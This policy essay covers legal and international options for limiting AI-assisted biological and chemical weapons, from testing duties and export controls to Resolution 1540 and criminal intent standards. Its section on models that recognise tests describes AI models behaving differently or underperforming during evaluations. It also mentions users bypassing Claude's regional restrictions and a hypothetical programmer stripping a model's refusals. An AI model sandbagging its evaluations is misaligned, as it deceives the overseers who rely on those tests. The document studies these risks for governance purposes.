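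*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia works with Z.ai, so it is not neutral. A month after publication, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse.

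Testing therefore delayed this release by two weeks but did not prevent it. Two weeks may be long enough to fix some software flaws, but not to strengthen DNA screening or prepare vaccines.

A duty to notify would be more useful if it also covered closed models. Open-weight models trail them by less than a year, so when a closed model reaches a dangerous level in biology, governments could have several months to strengthen controls on materials before an open-weight model may follow. The developer would send the full results to its own government and publish only a summary, because a detailed public ranking would help attackers choose a model.

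Publishing test results also lets outsiders criticise weak tests. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. A duty to publish results would have exposed that gap before the release. METR could criticise OpenAI only because OpenAI was willing to be reviewed.

A duty to test, with no duty to report the results, is the weakest of the four. It would prevent a developer from claiming that it had never looked for a hazard, and a court could later demand the records. But a careless developer could run a few easy tests and file the results away without any outsider knowing.

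Mitigation has the best chance of changing the model itself. The leading method is to remove hazardous material from the training data, since a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on filtered data were much harder to retrain for harm than models that developers had tried to make safe after training. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

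OpenAI got less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous content from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. The model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not reduced the biology data. The findings may be compatible, because a model can learn a lot of biology from half the material.

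Researchers also don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities, so filtering training data is an incomplete defence. It may make a model less useful to legitimate biologists, because the tasks it is most likely to affect are the ones they care about. Developers could also train selected capabilities into separate modules and leave those out of the public release, but researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

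Filtering has to happen before training, months before there is a finished model to test. A law that required filtering only after a bad test result would force the developer to train the model again. It would be cheaper to require filtering for every model above a certain scale and use the evaluation to check whether the filtering worked.

### What the law requires now

The European Union has the most demanding rules in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. Publishing the weights does not exempt the developer from these duties. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

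European law mostly amounts to a duty to test models and mitigate their risks, but it also lets regulators restrict weights. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. The Act lets the European Commission restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

EU rules also partly cover the biology company that OpenAI's test left out. Tse and colleagues explain that anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A legitimate company would probably comply, but a criminal would not.

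California's SB 53 is closer to a duty to test and publish. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a score above which a developer must withhold the weights. Zhang finds that governments have so far mostly required developers to be transparent about weapons and cyber risks, and have left the technical measures to them.

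China's main document on the subject, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is guidance. TC260, a national standards committee, published it on 15 September 2025. It refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

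The framework calls on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, warn users about the risks of downloaded models and state which uses they prohibit. TC260 issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, but *Beyond the Binary* finds that they focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

No US federal law requires developers to test their models for these hazards. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis of the administration's policy on AI models, argues that the government created a licensing system in practice. The export-control order to Anthropic kept two of its models offline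 until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The White House later exempted American open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, from its testing plan. As a result, the government has put the most pressure on hosted models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September, adds outside checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could verify that a company ran the tests it had promised, but the company can leave the accord.

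In June, Anthropic proposed a firmer rule that, according to the Congressional Research Service, would require frontier developers to test their models, mitigate catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, so the extra work of testing and protecting published weights would fall mainly on its competitors.

### Disagreement over thresholds

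Evaluators do not agree on what counts as dangerous. Gupta and colleagues point out that studies define a novice differently, cover different stages of an attack and use different scoring rules, so their results are hard to compare. Their own findings also depended on the criterion. The model's instructions sometimes reached expert level in all the weapons categories, but the researchers confirmed only for radiological weapons that the model made novices' plans materially better than public tools did.

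They recommend fixing the criteria before the study begins, so that a developer cannot choose a convenient definition after seeing the results. States could likewise agree in advance on a short list of common tests. For a duty to test and notify, they would need to agree only on what to measure and report, while a duty to withhold weights would not work without an agreed threshold.

Tests are also better at finding danger than at proving safety. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that no amount of investment was likely to change this soon. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A law that allowed publication only after a developer had proved its model safe could block every advanced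 model. A duty to report what the tests found, including what they could not rule out, avoids this problem.

### Models that recognise tests

Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. A model that behaves differently during an evaluation could appear less capable than it is. Retraining for harm offers some protection against this, because it rewards the model for performing as well as it can in the dangerous field. Testers with full access to the weights can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

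Neither method guarantees that testers will find everything. Governments should therefore treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one, and repeat important tests with new questions after release. If they found something the earlier tests missed, they could not undo the release, but they would know which other defences to strengthen.

### Distrust between states

A government may suspect that a rival's developers run easy tests or hide bad results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends coordinating evaluations so that they produce comparable evidence that others can review. It also calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax as well as European researchers, which suggests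 that testing has support in China's AI industry, although the report does not represent any government's position.

When a model's weights are open, any government that distrusts the developer's test results can repeat the tests after release. On 17 September 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released its own assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. The center did not need to inspect Z.ai's offices or see an unpublished model. A developer that reported false results would risk having a foreign laboratory publicly expose them within weeks.

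This kind of check comes too late to influence the release. Before publication, other states would have to rely on the developer's own government. That government could at least get access to the weights with less resistance than usual, since a company that plans to publish them in a month has little left to keep secret.

The burden on rivals would still be uneven. Testing a model by retraining it for harm is most relevant to open-weight releases, and China's leading developers depend on these more than America's do. A small developer would also struggle to match the budget of OpenAI's test. Governments could reduce both problems by running the test for free in a public laboratory.

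### Specialised biological tools

Most of these rules would not cover biological design tools. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk, for example, cover general-purpose models and depend mainly on how much computation was used in training. A July 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research covers some laboratory work that follows from computer-generated designs. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit purely computational research, including model development, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

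A duty could identify these tools by what they do. The World Internet Conference report already defines frontier AI to include leading models in specialised fields, with no minimum size or amount of computation. A law could similarly cover any new tool that designs biological sequences or toxic molecules and performs nearly as well as the best in its field.

University groups build many such tools and may have nobody who can run a full evaluation. Research funders could make a simpler review a condition of their grants, much as the new US policy makes federal money conditional on buying DNA from certified suppliers. The review would cover what the tool can design, whether its training data included hazardous material and how it compares with existing tools. Specialists would then test only the few tools that raised concern. None of this would affect tools already in circulation.

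## What would rules against misuse forbid, and whom would they bind?

Conduct-based rules already forbid almost everything a person would do to make a biological or chemical weapon with an AI model's help. Resolution 1540 requires every state to criminalize such acts, and the two weapons conventions impose similar duties on their members. The law is less clear about people less directly involved, such as a programmer who removes a model's refusals or someone who runs a site that hosts the altered copy. It also has gaps when an offender crosses a border.

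### What Resolution 1540 covers

Paragraph 1 of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids governments to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government would break this rule by training a model for a terrorist group's weapons work, but probably not by publishing a general model for everyone, because it would not be supporting anyone in particular.

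The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The definition covers lone students, armed groups and companies. It probably excludes a scientist working on an official government programme, whose state answers for that work under the BWC and the CWC.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors who make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. The paragraph applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", so it focuses on terrorism but also covers people with other motives, such as someone who poisons for money.

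These rules apply whatever tools the offender uses. A friend who knowingly runs a model for the offender is therefore assisting, and one who knowingly pays for the computing time is financing. The model cannot be an accomplice, because the rules bind only people and organisations.

The hardest acts to classify are those done entirely on a computer. A person who asks a model a few alarming questions has probably not attempted a crime, because most criminal laws require a real step towards committing it. Someone who designs a weapon on a computer and means to build it may already be "developing" one. The resolution defines neither "attempt" nor "develop", so each state's courts would have to decide what the terms cover.

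Paragraph 3 requires states to account for and secure "related materials", protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, including by checking end users. A government could meet part of this duty by screening DNA orders or requiring reports of suspicious chemical sales.

### Could weights count as "related materials"?

The resolution defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use a weapon or its means of delivery. They must also be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list.

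The weights of a capable model may well meet the condition about use, so the obstacle is listing. The WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* explains that neither the resolution nor its oversight committee requires any particular list, and that each state may adopt the one it considers appropriate. A state could therefore bring weights under paragraph 3 by listing them, but other states would not have to follow. China will have such a listing if it adopts its draft controls on very large models, though it could still argue that automatic licences for open releases are an appropriate control.

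Publication can also remove an item from export control. Export-control lists commonly exempt technical information already in the public domain, and the short-lived American rule on model weights exempted published weights.

A model's output could count as "technology" if it contained controlled technical information, and a company that sent it from its servers to a user abroad might be exporting it. If a downloaded model produces the same output on the user's own computer, nobody has transferred it.

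The resolution covers dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, more broadly than some scholars suggest. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, accepts that an autonomous system designed to deliver such a weapon would count as a "means of delivery", but argues that dual-use technologies seem to fall outside the resolution. However, only means of delivery have to be "specially designed" for weapons, while related materials need only be capable of such use.

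Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* is mainly about drones and other autonomous weapons. She objects that the resolution does not mention AI or software and was not written for goods that people can copy at almost no cost. She is right about copying, but the definition includes technology, so states could list AI models without changing the text.

Punzi wants the Council to extend the resolution to AI explicitly, and Nicolini wants either a substantial update or a new framework. If the Council told states to treat model weights as related materials, it would be restricting weights indirectly. A more acceptable decision would confirm that paragraph 2 applies to acts committed with AI and ask states to check that their criminal laws cover such acts. The Council left room for this in paragraph 11, which says it intends to take further decisions if necessary.

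### Treaty duties and national crimes

Meselson and Robinson (2003) note in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* that Article VII of the CWC explicitly requires members to pass criminal legislation that also covers their nationals abroad, while Article IV of the BWC leaves the choice of measures to each government. In 2003 only a minority of states had passed criminal laws on these weapons. National implementation was still among the subjects before BWC members in October 2025, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

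The United States has detailed criminal laws on both kinds of weapon. Section 175 of its criminal code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon. The same penalty applies to attempts, threats, conspiracy and knowingly assisting "a foreign state or any organization". The assistance clause does not mention helping a lone attacker, so prosecutors would have to charge that under the general law on aiding a crime.

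A lesser offence in the same section covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, and it requires no proof of a plan to attack. The maximum sentence is ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Prosecutors can build such a case on what the suspect had in the laboratory, which is easier to prove than intent.

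A separate statute, section 229, makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help or induce anyone else to do so. Courts may give even a broad statute like this a narrow reading. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a woman who had spread toxic chemicals to injure her husband's lover and caused a minor burn. The Court found no clear sign that Congress had meant to turn a local assault into a federal weapons crime.

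These criminal laws matter more because American regulation of laboratories is patchy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the country has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, only a programme that covers certain agents and toxins.

### Export rules that depend on the buyer's purpose

Most export controls begin with a list of goods, but some apply to unlisted goods if the exporter knows what the buyer intends. The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence for any item they cover if the exporter knows that someone will use it to make a chemical or biological weapon. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer it if the exporter deliberately ignored warning signs.

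The European Union's dual-use regulation has a similar clause that applies when exporters know of a weapons use or the authorities have told them of one. China's 2020 Export Control Law goes further in one respect, since it covers exporters who know or should know that an unlisted item may be used for weapons of mass destruction. All three already control exports according to the user's purpose, regardless of the size or ability of any AI model involved.

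These rules affect open-weight models less than hosted ones. The American regulations generally exclude software that anyone may download without restriction, so a developer that publishes weights is not exporting them to each dangerous user who downloads them. But a separate American rule bars US persons from supporting chemical or biological weapons work abroad, even if they supply nothing that the regulations control. An American who helped a foreign weapon-maker adapt a freely available model would break that rule.

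### Two proposals for an international crime

National laws work poorly when the offender, the helper and the evidence are in different countries. Meselson and Robinson pointed out that neither weapons convention requires a state to prosecute a foreigner on its territory for an offence committed elsewhere, and that neither has rules on extradition. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted a year later, does not impose those duties either.

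Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Robinson, a chemical weapons specialist at the University of Sussex, wanted a treaty that would treat these offences like aircraft hijacking or torture. According to the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law*, their Harvard Sussex Program developed the *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing ... Biological or Chemical Weapons* with international lawyers and published it in December 1998.

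The Harvard Sussex draft makes it a crime for any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons. It also covers attempts, threats and preparations for use, and it applies to anyone who knowingly "assists, encourages or induces, in any way" another person to commit the main offences. Official orders are no defence, so the draft applies to government scientists as well as terrorists. A reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful is a defence.

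Each member would have to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the crime took place. A suspect could not avoid extradition just by calling the offence political. Members would also have to help each other collect evidence, and to take practicable steps to stop preparations on their own territory.

The draft won some early support. The Netherlands presented it to a working group of the EU's Council in January 2002, and the British government said in November that it was ready to see the idea taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought the UN General Assembly's legal committee might agree on a text within a year, but no such treaty followed.

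In 2016, Russia tried a different route and brought its proposal to the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that decides by consensus and had been deadlocked for about twenty years. The March version covered only chemical terrorism. Other delegations asked Russia to add biological terrorism, and Russia saw no great obstacle to doing so, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements by Russia, Sri Lanka, United States, Italy* (2016). Russia's updated text, submitted in August, covered both and would have entered into force after 15 states joined.

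Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, argued that existing rules did not make the use of chemical weapons by non-state groups an international crime. He considered a separate treaty more realistic than amending the CWC, TASS reported. According to the UN Geneva record of the August debate, China called the subject highly relevant and wanted the Conference to negotiate the treaty, and India also welcomed the proposal. Switzerland had earlier seen value in a text consolidating existing norms.

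The United States replied that there were no serious gaps in the law and that the Russian text relied on the same national laws as the instruments it was meant to improve. UN Geneva also reported that Britain doubted a new treaty would make attacks harder or help punish attackers. Canada, Germany and Norway likewise preferred to work with existing measures. Russia was still pressing for talks in March 2017, according to TASS's *Russia suggests Conference on Disarmament discuss problem of bio and chemical terrorism* (2017).

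Both sides were partly right. States were not carrying out the law they already had, and under another treaty they would still have had to pass their own national statutes. But the American reply did not address the gap that Meselson and Robinson had identified, in which no state has to prosecute or extradite a foreign suspect. Russia also weakened its case by offering the treaty partly as a way to restart a stalled conference, which made the proposal look like a procedural move.

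### Intent, knowledge or recklessness

Anyone who drafts a conduct-based rule has to choose the state of mind that makes an act criminal. The strictest test for prosecutors is purpose: the accused wanted someone to make or use the weapon. Under a knowledge test, it is enough that the accused knew they were helping. Recklessness is easier to prove, because it requires only that the accused saw a serious risk and took it without good reason. (Legal systems label these differently, and some treat knowledge as a form of intent.)

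Suppose a company tests an open-weight model and publishes it. A programmer in another country removes the model's refusals and posts the altered copy on a hosting site. She wants recognition for her skill, but she has seen anonymous posts from people who say they want such a model for attacks. A man in a third country downloads her copy, uses it to plan a mass poisoning and tries to buy what he needs. He then tells the programmer his plan and asks her to fix a fault in the copy. She sends him the fix. Police arrest him before he has made anything.

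| Conduct | If the law requires purpose | If knowledge is enough | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man plans the attack and tries to buy materials | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The programmer posts the altered copy | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| The programmer sends the fix after hearing the plan | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The hosting site keeps the copy online after a general warning | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
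| The company publishes the original model | Not guilty | Not guilty | Depends on what its tests found |

The man's case is easy under every test, because he has gone beyond asking questions and taken a real step towards the attack. The programmer knowingly helped him with her fix, but a purpose test could miss her because she may not care whether he succeeds, or may even hope that he fails.

Resolution 1540 already requires all three countries to outlaw his attempt and her assistance. But it lets each country decide what a person must have known or intended to be guilty, so she might be a criminal in one country and not in another. Under the Harvard Sussex draft, her fix would be a crime in every member state, and any member state she entered would have to prosecute or extradite her. If she were American, she would also violate the rule against supporting weapons work abroad.

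The Russian text, at least in its March 2016 form, would have covered less. Its central offence, quoted in the Morning Star's *How a toxin weapons control initiative at the UN bombed*, was the intentional use of a chemical weapon to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. That would not cover an attack that police prevented, or a completed attack motivated only by personal revenge. The August version covered a wider range of activities.

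### Modifiers, hosts and developers

A government might prefer to ban all removal of safeguards, since it would then not have to prove what the programmer knew, but such a ban would make a thorough hazard evaluation illegal. Responsible developers also remove refusals when they test how dangerous a model could become, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss.

The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime offers a better template. It requires members to criminalise distributing programs made or adapted mainly for computer crime, but only if the distributor intends someone to use them that way, and it protects authorised testing. A similar offence for AI could cover a programmer who advertises an altered model to would-be poisoners, but not one who posts it out of curiosity.

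The main question for a hosting site is how specific its knowledge must be before it is liable, because every large host knows that somebody will misuse something it stores. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their services and failing to remove the group. A workable rule would make a host liable only if it had been told of a particular weapons plot involving its service and had not acted within a set time. This would limit the distribution of one altered copy of a model and leave the original developer free to publish.

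A recklessness test would be most damaging if it applied to developers. A company that tests its model and finds a hazard is aware of the risk, and a prosecutor could later use the test report as evidence, so the company would be easier to convict than a rival that never tested. Lawyers would advise companies either to withhold the model or to avoid finding out what it could do. The offence would in effect restrict the release of model weights, with courts imposing the restriction after the fact.

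Under a knowledge test, a developer is criminally liable only if it knows that a specific person or group is planning a weapon and helps anyway. The developer has the most influence over a model's abilities, yet it bears no criminal liability for a careless release. Regulators could cover some of that conduct with a separate duty to test models and report the results. They would fine companies for failing to meet that duty, not for what the tests found.

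The wording on assistance needs similar care. The Harvard Sussex text forbids assistance "in any way", but Meselson and Robinson describe the text as covering people who knowingly give substantial assistance. Adding the word "substantial" would protect someone whose help made no real difference, such as a librarian or the writer of a general software manual. Meselson and Robinson were open to changes that would better protect legitimate work.

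### Why intent is hard to read from use

Proving knowledge or purpose is difficult even for a company that can read the user's requests. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which people had used its Claude models for biological research that could support weapons development. The users had bypassed Claude's regional restrictions, and some had disguised their work. Yet Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. It withheld their names and countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

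The warning signs in these cases all have innocent explanations. A scientist in a blocked region may hide their location just to get a better tool. One researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in official progress reports vague, which could indicate a weapons project or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work. Another project had an explicit medical goal, although its results could also have served a harmful one. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

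Anthropic argues that openly hostile requests usually come from unsophisticated users, because skilled users can present the same work as medicine. Some scientists may not know the purpose of their research. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A law that requires knowledge of the weapons purpose would apply to the officials who directed such a programme but not to most of its staff.

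Several of the researchers in the September cases had state support. Even if the worst suspicions about them were true, paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 might not apply, because it covers only people acting without a state's lawful authority. The BWC would bind their governments, and the Harvard Sussex draft would have made the researchers themselves liable too.

Anthropic concludes that automatic filters cannot separate good from bad intent in advanced biology, and that such capabilities can be offered safely only to approved users. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models. Its evidence is still useful because it shows how ambiguous a user's requests can be, even when investigators have thousands of them to read. If the same scientists had used a downloaded model, investigators might have had no requests to read.

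### Deterrence, and stopping an attack early

Conduct-based rules do well on the tests of political acceptability. With a knowledge standard, they don't restrict publication, they place no special burden on any one country's AI industry, and governments can compare each other's statutes and prosecutions without seeing any weights. States can enforce them through existing courts.

The weakness of rules against misuse is that punishment usually comes after the harm and requires investigators to notice the crime and identify the culprit. In 2001, letters carrying a biological agent killed five people in the United States. The FBI took until 2008 to prepare a case against a scientist at a government laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. He had worked with such agents lawfully for years, so his access to them would not have looked suspicious.

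The threat of prison does little to deter people who expect to die in the attack or never to be identified. Longer sentences would not change this, and American law already allows life imprisonment. If a potential helper sees a 5% chance of a 20-year sentence, the expected penalty is one year. If better detection raised that chance to 20%, the expected penalty would rise to four years with no change in the law. Deterrence probably works best on people like the programmer, the financier or the host, who have careers and property to lose and do not want to become martyrs.

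Supporters of criminal rules can reply that laws against attempts, conspiracy and unexplained possession let police act before an attack, if something alerts them in time. In June 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who had produced a toxin and was planning an attack, after a foreign intelligence service noticed his online purchases. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020.

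Purchases are often better evidence than conversations with a model, because they show that the buyer is acting and not just curious. Records kept by DNA suppliers and reports of suspicious chemical sales would give police more leads. In the invented case, a seller's report could have led police to the man, and his messages would then have led them to the programmer.

The earlier police intervene, the more their evidence looks like legitimate research, and a scientist could face arrest over an unusual order or a badly worded question. The American possession offence and the defence of reasonable belief in the Harvard Sussex draft both allow the accused to show a peaceful purpose. Investigators should check for such a purpose with the laboratory's biosafety officer or the body that funds the work before making an arrest. When the buyer and seller are in different countries, investigators also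 need a quick way to exchange records, since records that take months to obtain may arrive after the attack.

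## Which of these duties might the permanent members accept?

The permanent members are most likely to accept duties aimed at non-state actors, such as criminal laws against weapons work and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They accepted broadly similar duties in 2004, when all five voted for Resolution 1540. They are much less likely to accept a binding international duty on AI models, because the United States has repeatedly rejected global rules for AI.

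### How Resolution 1540 won a unanimous vote

The United States first tried a voluntary arrangement, launching the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003. Its members agreed to intercept suspected shipments of weapons materials. Membership was by invitation only, which limited its appeal, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study from the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation. The weapons treaties also left gaps, because they had different members and provisions. In February 2004, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that had supplied other countries' nuclear programmes. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months later.

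The text required little of the permanent members. None of them wanted terrorists to acquire these weapons, and each already controlled exports of sensitive goods. The drafters removed a reference to intercepting shipments after China objected to it. That reference might have given legal cover to the American initiative. The resolution also preserved states' rights and duties under existing treaties and set no penalty for governments that failed to comply.

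Most of the opposition came from states without a veto. India, which was not on the Council, complained that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would monitor the monitors. The sponsors responded by adding references to cooperation through regional and international organisations. Pakistan, then an elected member, had similar doubts but voted for the resolution.

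India's objection would apply at least as strongly to a new resolution on DNA suppliers. In 2004 the Council could argue that it was closing an urgent gap in the law on terrorism. A screening duty would regulate an ordinary industry, including in countries that had no part in drafting it. The permanent members also need four other votes to pass a resolution and every government's cooperation to carry it out.

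### How well states have carried it out

More than 180 states have sent the resolution's oversight committee at least one report on their laws, but this is weak evidence of compliance because a report can show large gaps. Only 47 states, about a quarter of the UN's members, had submitted voluntary action plans when the Stimson Center published its study. A survey of governments' designated contacts reached 105 countries and drew 34 replies, and many of the contacts were unsure of their role.

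Part of the problem is that states must adopt "appropriate" and "effective" laws, and governments disagree about what those words require. The committee's experts cannot approach a government uninvited, and they have no authority to tell it which duties matter most. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide, but the committee never produced one. Ministries with few staff must choose among overlapping demands from several treaties, and they tend to start with those they already care about or can get help with.

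A new duty would be easier to carry out if it required a specific action. An official can check whether the law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, but has to judge whether controls on biological materials are "appropriate". The Stimson study also found that help with compliance works better when it brings a clear development benefit. Free screening tools for a country's young biotechnology industry would bring such a benefit.

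In November 2022 the Council voted unanimously to extend the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032. The members have found it harder to agree on what the committee should do. The committee consists of all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can delay its work. In August 2025 the British diplomat Caroline Quinn urged them to agree on a programme of work. She also complained of "unwarranted objections" that had kept the experts from attending outreach events (Quinn (2025), in *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all States to fully implement*). She did not say which members had objected.

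If a new duty required a Security Council committee to approve each update to a list of genetic sequences by consensus, a single member could block updates while the technology moved on. It would be safer to leave the technical details to a standards body or to the national regulators who certify suppliers.

### What the United States has said

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC. He promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" and hoped the UN could play a constructive role, but did not explain how the system would work. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

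These positions are compatible. Washington is willing to use AI to police a weapons treaty but does not want an international body to regulate AI. Trump repeated that objection in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, when he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A resolution about DNA suppliers and criminal law would therefore be more likely to win US support if, like Resolution 1540, it did not mention AI.

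The 2025 proposal departed from earlier American policy. BWC members spent six years negotiating a verification protocol, with declarations and site visits, until President George W. Bush's administration rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets.

An AI system could compare a state's declarations with its scientific publications and trade records and flag inconsistencies for people to investigate. It would have limited material, because only a little over half of BWC members file the annual declarations they have promised. It also could not determine why a laboratory was doing a particular experiment. A government whose declarations were flagged would want to know who had built the system. An open-weight model might help, since each state could examine it and repeat the analysis on its own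 computers.

Trust would be hard to build in any case. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion spreads from one area to others. Paxton worries that China could see American efforts to deny it advanced AI as a threat, and then revise its view of American intentions on biological weapons. Duties aimed at criminals avoid part of this problem, because neither government has to show that its own programmes are peaceful.

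### What Russia, China, Britain and France have said

Russia says it wants a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the BWC. In 2022 it used the treaty's complaint procedures to accuse the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine and to ask the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. The United States denied the accusation. On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for the commission. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained.

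Four weeks later, the same fifteen governments unanimously extended the 1540 committee's mandate. The two votes suggest that the permanent members can still cooperate against non-state actors even though they cannot agree on how to investigate each other.

Russia has been wary of the Security Council taking up AI. At the Council's first debate on the subject, in July 2023, the Russian delegate questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all and called for an expert discussion that might take several years. Russia would probably be more comfortable with a criminal-law text, since it proposed a treaty against chemical and biological terrorism in 2016.

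China has said the most in favour of international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, called on states to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked for shared governance rules and technical standards, as EconoTimes noted. China also supports a binding verification protocol for the BWC. But it wants international institutions to write AI rules with developing countries taking part, so it could refuse standards that American agencies write and American companies administer.

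Britain and France are the least likely to block a new duty. Neither has used its veto since 1989. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China and France joined it in a declaration that named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. Russia did not sign the declaration, which was not binding. France would have to apply the European Union's proposed screening rules if they became law, so it has reason to want other countries' suppliers to face the same costs.

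### The stalled talks on verifying the BWC

BWC members created a working group in December 2022 to strengthen the treaty. It covers compliance and verification, national laws, scientific developments and help for poorer countries. The group decides by consensus, and members did not agree on a verification system at its sessions in August and December 2025. They must hold their next review conference by the end of 2027.

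Verification is especially hard for biology because a laboratory studying a disease to make a vaccine may use much of the same equipment as one studying it to make a weapon. In the talks, Western governments have generally put more weight on compliance and national laws, while many developing countries want firmer promises of technology and assistance. A package has to satisfy both groups, and one member's refusal can block it.

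Members could adopt a screening duty before they settle the dispute over verification, because regulators can check whether commercial suppliers examined their orders without deciding whether a government has a secret weapons programme. If members attached screening to a wider package on verification, any opponent of the package could delay screening too.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi first took up AI this year at their summit in Beijing in May. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Bessent's aim is hard to reconcile with either government's policy on open models, because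 non-state actors can download any model a developer publishes.

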